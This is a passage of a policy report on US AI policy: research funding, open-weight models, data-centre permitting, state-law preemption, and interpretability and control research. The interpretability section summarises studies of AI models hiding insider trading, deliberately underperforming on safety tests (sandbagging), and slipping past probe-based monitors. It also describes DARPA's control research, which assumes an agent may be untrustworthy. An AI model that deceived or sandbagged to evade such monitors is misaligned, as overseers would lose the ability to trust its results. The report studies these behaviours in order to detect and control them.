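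The money pays for people and services at the centre, which will coordinate the partners, build a single web portal, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. NSF ruled out spending the award on hardware for researchers' projects, research by the centre itself, or competitions to fund additional resources. A university group that wants to train a model will therefore still depend on what agencies and companies contribute. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years if it has the funds. The award does not give NAIRR the basis in law that the CREATE AI Act would.

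### A research strategy and meetings with small firms

America's AI Action Plan also recommended that OSTP publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. OSTP had already begun this work, requesting public comments in April 2025. Such a strategy sets priorities for the research money that federal agencies already have. It could favour open models, but that is not part of the recommendation.

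Only the last of the five actions mentions open models. NTIA is to convene companies and other interested parties to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. This new task includes none of the monitoring that NTIA recommended in 2024. Small firms could get practical advice at the meetings, for example on choosing a model or complying with privacy rules, but the plan offers them no money for hardware or staff. It is unclear whether NTIA had held any meetings by mid-2026.

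### No money for a frontier open model

None of the five actions funds an open model at the frontier, even though the passage's stated aim is for America to have leading open models. No action specifies a model to build, a sum to spend or an agency responsible for producing it. The actions could still help indirectly, since researchers could use NAIRR to train smaller models and the research strategy might steer agencies towards a larger one. A separate section of the plan recommends investing in research on new approaches that advance AI capabilities. A developer could publish the results, but the section does not require openness.

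The only funding that followed from the passage was $35 million for NAIRR operations. NSF did not allow the centre to spend it on training, and it would not have been enough to train a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The plan could have recommended that Congress appropriate that much.

The plan also makes little use of procurement to promote open models. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) notes that it does not encourage federal agencies to use them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had argued in 2023 that the government could be a market for open technology and require it in contracts. Another section of the plan proposes a purchasing system that would let agencies choose among several models and customise them freely. Open models would suit that system well, but they would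 have to compete with closed ones for each contract.

### Reception

CSET described the early reaction to the whole plan as largely positive, perhaps because the plan had adopted so many ideas from the public consultation, including support for open models. Many of those who praised the passage on open models had asked for something like it. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that the White House had turned a highly technical topic into an urgent national concern. His company had asked for NAIRR funding in its submission.

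The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* was more reserved. It mostly listed what to watch as agencies carry out the plan, and it welcomed no particular model or company. The list includes the NTIA meetings, NAIRR, and sections that do not mention open models but could affect open-source developers, such as one that recommends keeping software from foreign adversaries out of American AI infrastructure.

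The technology-policy analyst Daniel Castro told FedScoop that the administration had made the "right call". He argued that open models lower the cost of entry for American developers and spread American technology abroad, and that restrictions could hold back innovation. FedScoop also reported that critics worried about misuse and security. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since Castro described the benefits of open models in general, while the strongest worry, as NTIA had explained, concerns particular future models with dangerous capabilities. A government could promote most releases and still test the most capable models before release, but the passage does not provide for that.

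Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies defended the plan's restraint on procurement. She told FedScoop that the government had not yet made full use of open models, but that proprietary software is often appropriate and an action plan was the wrong place to be too prescriptive. Agencies would then have to decide which kind of model suits a task, and those without staff who can run a model may find a closed service easier.

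### gpt-oss, the Allen Institute and the ATOM Project

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the plan. It had announced in March that an open-weight model was coming, so the plan cannot have prompted the release. The larger of the two versions has about 117 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion of them for each token, and can run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI released the weights under a permissive licence but withheld the training data. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model, as a free and paid service without releasing the weights.

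Training the larger version of gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to its model card. At $3.39 an hour, that would cost about $7.1 million, not counting earlier experiments and staff. The startup in the example above, with its 1.44 million GPU-hours, would have about two-thirds of the computing time OpenAI needed to train this strong open model. Cheaper short-term contracts could therefore help newcomers train useful open models, though not ones that match the best closed models.

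Federal money for open models came later that month, outside the five actions. NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for the Allen Institute for AI's project on open models for science. The institute, a non-profit that develops OLMo, publishes training data and code along with the weights, so this grant fits the plan's argument about academic research better than gpt-oss does. NSF's share came from an existing programme for research infrastructure, which takes many months to select projects, so NSF had almost certainly been considering the proposal before the plan appeared.

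Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) on 4 August 2025, the day before gpt-oss came out, arguing that the country needed to do much more. He argued that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in quality and adoption, and that researchers and companies build on the best open model they can get, wherever it comes from. The project counted at least five Chinese laboratories releasing models that matched or beat the best American open model. It called for at least one American laboratory dedicated to open models, with more than 10,000 of the latest chips.

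Renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost about $206 million at $2.35 an hour, or $297 million at $3.39. The Allen Institute's grant comes to about $30 million a year, so ATOM's laboratory would need roughly seven to ten times as much just to rent chips, before paying for salaries and data. Newer chips would cost more to rent but do more work per hour.

Lambert has an interest in the proposal, because his employer is an obvious candidate to run such a laboratory. The release of gpt-oss also weakened his comparison with China within a day. But one release did not commit OpenAI to more, and a company that makes its money from closed models has a reason to keep its best model private. A laboratory with a duty to publish would not face that conflict. It would still have to decide what to do if its tests found that a finished model could help people build weapons, and neither the plan nor ATOM's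 call for more chips settles who should make that decision.

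## Energy, infrastructure and deregulation in the US plan

A laboratory like the one ATOM proposed would need a building with enough power for 10,000 chips. America's AI Action Plan has far more on buildings, power and chips than on open models. One of its three chapters is mostly about infrastructure, another includes a programme for exporting American AI, and the plan's first section is about removing regulation. These measures do not distinguish between open and closed developers, so their effect on open release depends on who can use them.

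### Permits and federal land

The plan attributes slow construction partly to environmental permits. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study a project's environmental effects before it funds or approves the project, and a full study can take years. A categorical exclusion lets the agency skip the study for a type of work that normally has no significant effect. The plan recommends new exclusions for data centres and directs agencies to adopt suitable ones from each other. FAST-41 gives large infrastructure projects a public timetable for their federal permits, and the plan would extend it to all eligible data centres and the power projects that serve them.

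Builders normally need approval from the Army Corps of Engineers before they fill wetlands or streams. A nationwide permit approves a class of projects in advance. According to AGORA's copy, the plan asks officials to explore a nationwide permit for data centres that would let builders start without notifying the Corps and would cover sites as large as a modern AI data centre.

President Trump signed a permitting order on the day the plan came out, turning several of these ideas into instructions. It defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the order requires the Army to decide whether data centres need a new nationwide permit. It also lets agencies use one consultation to assess how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species, and opens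 federal land, including military bases, to data centres and their power supply.

Biden had also ordered agencies in January 2025 to lease federal land for AI infrastructure and related clean energy projects, as described in AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Trump revoked the order in July, as TechTarget reported, but kept the leasing policy without the link to clean energy. The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy named four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

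The federal measures help some builders much more than others. NEPA applies only where a federal agency funds, approves or hosts a project. A company that builds on private land with its own money deals mostly with county zoning boards, state air regulators and the local utility. The plan also recommends reducing regulations under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, though TechTarget described it as letting technology companies skirt those acts. Agencies can reduce the regulations only within the limits Congress set.

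### The grid

To stabilise the electricity grid, the plan proposes that the government stop power plants from closing too early and use backup generators during peak demand. To get more out of the existing grid, utilities would upgrade lines and grid software, and large customers would cut their consumption at critical moments. To then expand supply, grid operators would give priority to connecting plants they can turn on when needed and newer sources such as enhanced geothermal and nuclear power, but the plan does not list wind or solar.

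The Energy Department had begun keeping old plants open before the plan appeared. In May 2025 it used emergency powers to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, then renewed the order every 90 days. The plant's owner put the net cost through September at $80 million, which the region's electricity customers have to cover. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to write rules for connecting customers that need more than 20 megawatts. Customers willing to cut consumption on request would get a faster review.

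### Chips, export packages and the Genesis Mission

The plan directs the Commerce Department to get a good return on its subsidies for chip factories and to drop subsidy conditions unrelated to making chips. A month after the plan's release, the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had already been awarded in grants but not yet received. More American factories could make chips cheaper or easier to get, but they take years to build, and most open developers train on Nvidia chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

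The export programme has a more direct connection to open models. Its packages combine chips and data centre equipment with models, security and applications, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank can help finance the packages that Commerce selects. A package can include an open model, which might appeal to a foreign government that wants to run its own AI service, but the plan doesn't favour open models over closed ones in these packages. The programme also can't ensure that buyers use American models, because they can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on the hardware they bought.

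Other parts of the plan call for investment in AI for science, which has attracted much more money than open models have. According to the government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the order launching the Genesis Mission was issued on 24 November 2025. Under the mission, the Energy Department is to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training and using scientific models. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration committed more than $5 billion to the mission across at least 15 agencies, over 60 times the National Science Foundation's share of the Allen Institute grant. Agencies could publish the weights of models they train under the mission, but the order doesn't require them to.

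### The electricity behind one open training run

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a strong open model, used an estimated 4.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 400 American homes use in a year. This estimate multiplies the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported by 1.53 kilowatts per chip. An eight-chip server of the type DeepSeek used draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip including its share of processors, memory and fans. Cooling and other losses in the building might add 20 per cent, which brings the total to 1.53 kilowatts.

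A one-gigawatt data centre running at full load uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day and would match the electricity used in V3's final run in a little over four hours. The other figures below use the same assumptions. The last row is a hypothetical run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws. It assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated peak.

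| Training run | GPU-hours | Electricity | Time for a one-gigawatt data centre to use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, larger version (2025) | 2.1 million | 3.2 GWh | 3.2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.788 million | 4.3 GWh | 4.3 hours |
| Hypothetical run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | 106 GWh | 4.4 days |

The estimate leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments and the work that turned V3 into R1. Even if these took ten times as much electricity as the final run, the total would be less than two days' use by the data centre. Serving users could take much more. A company that ran 10,000 H100s for a year to answer prompts would use about 134 gigawatt-hours, more than 30 times V3's final run. Nobody can add up the electricity used to run an open model, because thousands of people may be running copies on their own machines.

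For permits, the power a developer needs at any one time matters more than the total energy it uses. DeepSeek trained V3 for about 57 days on 2,048 chips, which together need roughly 3 megawatts. ATOM's 10,000 chips would need about 15 megawatts if they were H100s, and somewhat more if they were newer models. Both figures are far below the 100 megawatts in the permitting order, which is enough for about 65,000 H100s. Developers of this size can usually rent space in an existing data centre rather than build one.

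### Federal rules and FTC orders

The plan's deregulation section starts with existing federal rules that hinder AI. The White House science office, OSTP, was to ask businesses and the public to identify these rules, and the White House budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. OSTP issued its request in September 2025. Developers of open-weight models had little to gain from this review, because almost no federal rule dealt with publishing weights. The reporting duties imposed under Biden had already ended, and the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only closed models.

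The plan calls for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to review the investigations it opened under Biden, along with its final orders and settlements, and to drop or change any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool. The earlier commission had barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service, objecting that customers could use the tool to produce false reviews in bulk. The new commission decided that the possibility of misuse did not by itself break the law.

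Rytr did not publish weights, but the reasoning in its case matters for companies that do. A rule that made suppliers liable because customers might deceive people would affect open developers most, since they cannot monitor their users. The decision protects them for now, but a future commission could return to the earlier view.

### From grant conditions to an order against state laws

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The plan proposed a milder measure, under which agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding if its rules might make the money less effective. The government would not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, though the plan did not name any state law as imprudent.

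On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which went much further. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as protection from inconsistent and costly state rules. As Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* explains, the order works through several agencies:

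- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, some of which it may refer to the task force.
- States with such laws lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband programme, and agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
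- The FTC explains when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The order cannot override a state law by itself, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) points out. It also describes the FTC theory as untested. Under that theory, a state that makes developers correct for bias may be forcing them to give users deceptive answers. The claim that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce is also harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production even though most of the farms it affected were in other states.

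The executive branch may also have trouble attaching conditions to the broadband money. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call in *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) that it has limited power to change the terms of grants that Congress created. About $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion remains after states' plans for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

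### A year of the December order

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce appears to have missed the March deadline for its list, and the FTC did not propose its policy statement until July. NTIA, which runs the broadband programme, had to specify which states would lose money but still had not done so by the end of September, when six senators from both parties asked it to release the delayed guidance on the remaining funds (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

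*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, found no indication in June that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. But in April the Justice Department had joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) says the parties agreed to an order temporarily stopping Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law or its replacement. The order leaves both laws valid and does not decide whether either is constitutional.

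Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one based on notices to consumers. The federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had already expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

The White House had a clearer effect in Utah, where it opposed a state AI bill by letter. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it did not advance in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent and plans to reintroduce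 the bill.

The order deterred few legislators elsewhere. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts to override state laws had become a statute by the end of November.

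### Whether the state laws reach open developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they deploy such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not exempt open models, and it counts a model as deployed when others can use, modify or copy it, which includes publishing its weights.

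SB 53 would still let a developer publish a model's weights. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk or require developers to be able to shut models down. Its security requirement applies only to unreleased weights, so a company doesn't breach it by releasing them. The law also avoids SB 1047's difficulty with modified copies, because it covers only developers who themselves used enough computing power to cross the threshold.

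New York's RAISE Act could have been harder on open developers than the version that became law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As with SB 1047, open developers might have found that test hard to meet because users can remove their models' safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that replaced most of it with duties close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

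Few open developers, if any, have crossed the threshold. V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were well below it, and gpt-oss would have taken less than 10^25 operations even if every chip had run at its rated peak. Renting enough H100s for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $163 million at $2.35 an hour, more than the whole five-year Allen Institute grant. Some open models from 2026 may be closer to the threshold, but many developers don't publish how much computing they used. A large company that published a frontier model would have to report it, but it would already have the same duties for its closed models.

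Two less prominent California laws affect open releases much more. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It has no computing threshold, and it covers free models and people who substantially modify someone else's model. Preparing the summary is real work for a small team, though the disclosure also brings open-weight models slightly closer to open-source AI. SB 942 requires generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, video and audio they produce. From 2027, a later amendment will also bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering systems that don't add these marks, which could affect Hugging Face.

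Congress could override these laws where an executive order cannot. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft from June would have overridden AB 2013 and parts of SB 942 and moved the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The frontier rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is also 10^26 operations. In November, Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the draft, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to this. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version may have the better chance there.

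### Who gains

Most open developers rent their computing power, so they would benefit if new data centres lowered rents. So would companies that host open models for others, which compete largely on price. On this view, it doesn't matter that Amazon or Microsoft gets the permit for a data centre, because anyone who pays can use its chips. The measures could help open developers more than a small grant would, since they affect the cost of everything a developer trains or runs.

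The 40 per cent rise in H100 rents in early 2026 gives little support to this argument so far. Rents might have risen even more without the plan, and few data centres that benefited from it could have opened by then. But rents will fall only if supply grows faster than demand, and the companies building the largest data centres are also among the biggest users of chips. Several of them sell closed models or have invested in companies that do. They can keep scarce chips for themselves and their partners, and they get faster permits and federal land directly.

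Another industry argument for a single national rule is that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made this argument at a debate in December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. Schruers's argument is reasonable for AB 2013, which applies to developers of any size, but much weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which do not cover small developers.

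Owners of large data centres therefore benefit most clearly, while open developers have to wait for cheaper computing that may not come. The government could have shared the gains more widely by requiring companies that build on federal land to set aside some computing time for open models. One per cent of the electricity a one-gigawatt data centre uses in a year would power about 20 training runs the size of V3's. Neither the plan nor the permitting order includes such a requirement.

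## Interpretability and control research in the plans

America's AI Action Plan also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them. Outside researchers need open weights for much of this work, but the plan covers it in a separate section that does not mention open models.

### The plan's section

In AGORA's copy of the plan, the section begins with the admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a language model works but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, so they have trouble predicting its behaviour. The plan treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. It presents the research as a way to use AI in more places, not as a condition for building more powerful systems.

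The section recommends three actions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, runs a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working as intended under hostile inputs.
- OSTP gives the same three subjects priority in its National AI R&D Strategic Plan.
- Several agencies and their academic partners organise a hackathon, at which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

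The plan does not explain "use control", a term that nuclear weapons specialists use for preventing unauthorised use.

None of the three actions has a budget or a deadline. In its introduction to the plan, the White House says the goals are for "near-term execution" but gives no dates. Neither the introduction nor the interpretability section mentions that people might lose control of an AI system. Biden's order had listed evading human control among the dangers that defined a dual-use model.

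Two policy groups welcomed the section. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a call for "major investment" in this research as the heart of the plan. That description is generous, since the plan doesn't name a sum. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) praised the interpretability and control measures but was concerned about the plan's treatment of state regulation. It had also asked the government to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. The section includes neither proposal.

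Government purchasing has since moved away from giving agencies access to models' internals. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid contract terms that force vendors to disclose model weights. This protects vendors' trade secrets, but it also means an agency using a closed model will usually depend on the vendor to investigate why the model failed. An agency that runs an open-weight model can ask its own staff or a university to investigate.

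A different criticism, in Insurance Journal (2025), is that the plan ignores how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make models even harder to understand. The section does describe only today's systems, but it lets DARPA choose the research topics, and DARPA has included more advanced systems.

### What researchers can do only with the weights

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Activations are the intermediate steps between the prompt and the answer. Someone who runs the model on their own machine, rather than through an online service, can record the activations and change them to see the effect.

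| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Changes the prompt and compares the answers | An ordinary online service |
| Probing | Trains a simple classifier to recognise something, such as a false statement, from the activations | Reading activations |
| Sparse autoencoders | Trains a second network to split the activations into features that people can interpret more easily | Reading activations in very large numbers |
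| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes | Reading and changing activations |
| Steering | Adds a pattern to the activations to push the answers in a chosen direction | Changing activations |

Patching and steering provide stronger evidence than probing. Probing may show that a pattern usually accompanies false statements, but this does not prove that the model uses the pattern to produce them. If changing the pattern changes the answer, the researcher has evidence that the pattern helps cause the answer.

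Developers of closed models can use all these methods on their own models, and they publish some of the results. They could let outsiders read activations through an online service, but the leading companies generally do not, partly because this would make their models easier to copy. Outside researchers therefore need either an invitation from a developer or an open-weight model. With an open-weight model, they can publish an experiment that others can repeat on an identical copy years later. They can also train a known fault into the model and check whether a method finds it.

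Running a large open model still takes more chips than most university groups have. In 2024, before the action plan, NSF awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University. It runs large open models on shared hardware and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and change the models' activations. This is probably the clearest example of federally funded interpretability research that depends on companies publishing their weights.

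In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, trained probes on activations from an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using simple examples of honest and deceptive responses. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including ones where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Given one deceptive and one honest response, their probe scored the deceptive one higher between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. When they set it to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

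The researchers still considered the probe too weak to be a robust defence. Deception may be rare in normal use, which is one reason to agree. Suppose a service produced a million honest responses a day and 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of the 100, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 100 for every correct one. A company could use the probe to choose responses for closer inspection, but it could not block every response the probe flagged.

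A probe may also fail when someone trains the model to mislead it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which would sandbag under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Reading the answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well. Probes were more promising, but behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make the probes give wrong results. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

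Results from open models may not apply to the best closed ones, which are larger and trained differently. Researchers also cannot tell from open weights alone which training examples produced a behaviour, so some studies need a fully open model such as OLMo.

### AI Forge

In response to the plan, DARPA developed a programme called AI Forge with NSF and with help from CAISI. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA argues that private companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff.

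Two of the interpretability challenges in DARPA's report require very different access to a model. In one, researchers must find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. This requires either open weights or unusual cooperation from a closed developer, though the report does not discuss open-weight models. In the other, researchers must find out why a system failed after a long series of steps "without access to model internals", which is useful for agencies that buy closed models.

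The control challenges go further than the action plan's text. They are meant to help people keep meaningful control over "future, more capable AI systems", and one starts from the assumption that an AI agent may not be trustworthy. Control research generally looks for ways to limit what a system may do, watch it while it works, and stop or correct it when it departs from its instructions. DARPA acknowledges that approving every action in advance would be too slow and suggests requiring approval only when the stakes are high.

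Most of these controls operate outside the model. An agency that runs an open-weight model can use them as easily as the developer of a closed model can, but they are not included when someone downloads the model. DARPA also wants controls built into the model itself, though fine-tuning might remove those.

Another challenge concerns records of where a system came from and what changed between versions. Such records could be particularly useful for open models, since an agency may want to use a variant fine-tuned by a stranger. Under robustness, DARPA says it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data taken from the internet, and asks for methods that limit the harm from manipulated data. Agencies that use open-weight models would need these methods too, since they can rarely inspect the training data.

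### Money and results so far

AI Forge funds small, short projects. A university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle on a single challenge, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The best teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and the winners get 12 months to carry them out. In the first cycle, no project could cost more than $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. The programme provides computing on top of that, as cloud services or credits for using companies' models. Credits for a closed model would normally give access only to its answers, whereas a team with cloud chips could run an open model and examine its activations.

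DARPA has not announced a total budget for these projects. Ten awards at the maximum would cost $15 million, about half of what the Allen Institute for AI receives each year for its open models. The programme favours open research, as DARPA expects the teams to publish their work under permissive open-source licences. But principal investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and only universities and military academies can lead projects, so independent interpretability groups would have to join as partners.

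By late August 2026, 13 months after the plan, 129 institutions had joined the programme's forum, but the programme had no active projects or published results. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found the same pattern across the plan: agencies had made the most progress on recommendations they could carry out by issuing a document, and less on those that depended on money, construction or agreement with others. It classed seven of 103 recommendations as completed and 54 as partly implemented, but did not discuss the three on interpretability.

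DARPA had planned to revise the research agenda every six months and had done so by late October. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle and uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new agenda adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results that exceed human expertise. One control challenge now concerns AI systems that conduct research and development on their own. It is unclear whether any first-cycle project had started by then.

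DARPA is also funding CLARA, a programme it launched in February 2026 to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The programme aims to build systems whose conclusions people can check through proofs, instead of explaining a finished language model afterwards. CLARA includes hackathons, but only for its own teams, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The broader academic hackathon that the action plan proposed does not appear to have taken place.

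### The missing R&D strategic plan

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan dates from the Obama administration, and Trump and Biden each updated it, according to *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Biden's 2023 version included the safety and security of AI systems among its strategies. Its replacement is to cover the next three to five years, according to *90 FR 17835* (2025), NITRD's collection of public comments on the new plan.

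OSTP appears not to have published the replacement. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* on 20 August that OSTP still owed an AI plan. She may have meant a different document, because a national security strategy for science and technology published three days earlier calls for more detailed plans for individual technologies. MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* reports that OSTP and the National Security Council will coordinate these plans.

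Other documents have set some of the priorities in the meantime. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that a September 2025 memo on research budgets told agencies to focus on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", among other subjects. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, also updates the government's list of critical technologies, which agencies consult when they set research budgets, write export rules and screen foreign investment. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* notes that "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security" have replaced the list's AI entries on safety and responsible use and on assurance.

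The change of wording probably matters less than it seems, since much of the research would fit under either set of headings. But it narrows the stated purpose, because work on trust or responsible use now has to count as security or control. Like the action plan's section, the strategy does not connect this research with open models, and as Stan points out, it never mentions open weights or open-source software.

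None of these documents provides money, and NSF's budget is uncertain. The administration's 2027 request would cut that budget by more than half, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*. Congress decides the final amount and rejected a similar cut for 2026. Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, acknowledged in July 2026 that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The administration pledged the $5 billion mainly for using AI in science, not for explaining how AI works. With a smaller budget, NSF could still sponsor AI Forge but would have less money for longer projects such as the one at Northeastern.

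### Funding in the UK, the EU and China

In July 2025 AISI, the UK government institute behind the sandbagging study, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making advanced AI behave as intended and keeping it under human control. The fund began with £15 million from the government and partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. It had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined and AISI announced the first 60 grants, in eight countries.

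That is about $36 million, or the cost of 24 AI Forge projects at the maximum price. The British grants are smaller, averaging at most about £450,000 each, but researchers in other countries can apply for them. Some of the money comes from companies whose models the researchers might criticise, though AISI's leadership gives the project some protection from their influence. AISI also employs its own interpretability and control researchers, so it can start work without waiting for a university to win a grant.

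The European Union funds this research through general research programmes. A 2024 call under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, offered about €15 million for explainable and robust AI. Explainability is broader than interpretability because it includes methods that give users reasons for a decision without examining the model's activations. In 2025 the European Commission also sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for loss of control. This work supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so most of it measures risks rather than investigating how models work.

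China's National Natural Science Foundation has funded a major research programme on explainable and general-purpose AI methods since the early 2020s. The programme includes basic theory and new model designs, so its spending cannot be compared directly with the Alignment Project's, and China does not publish a total for interpretability or control research. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which official standards and cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, warns that AI might escape human control and recommends making systems easier to explain. It provides guidance for developers and users but no research funding.

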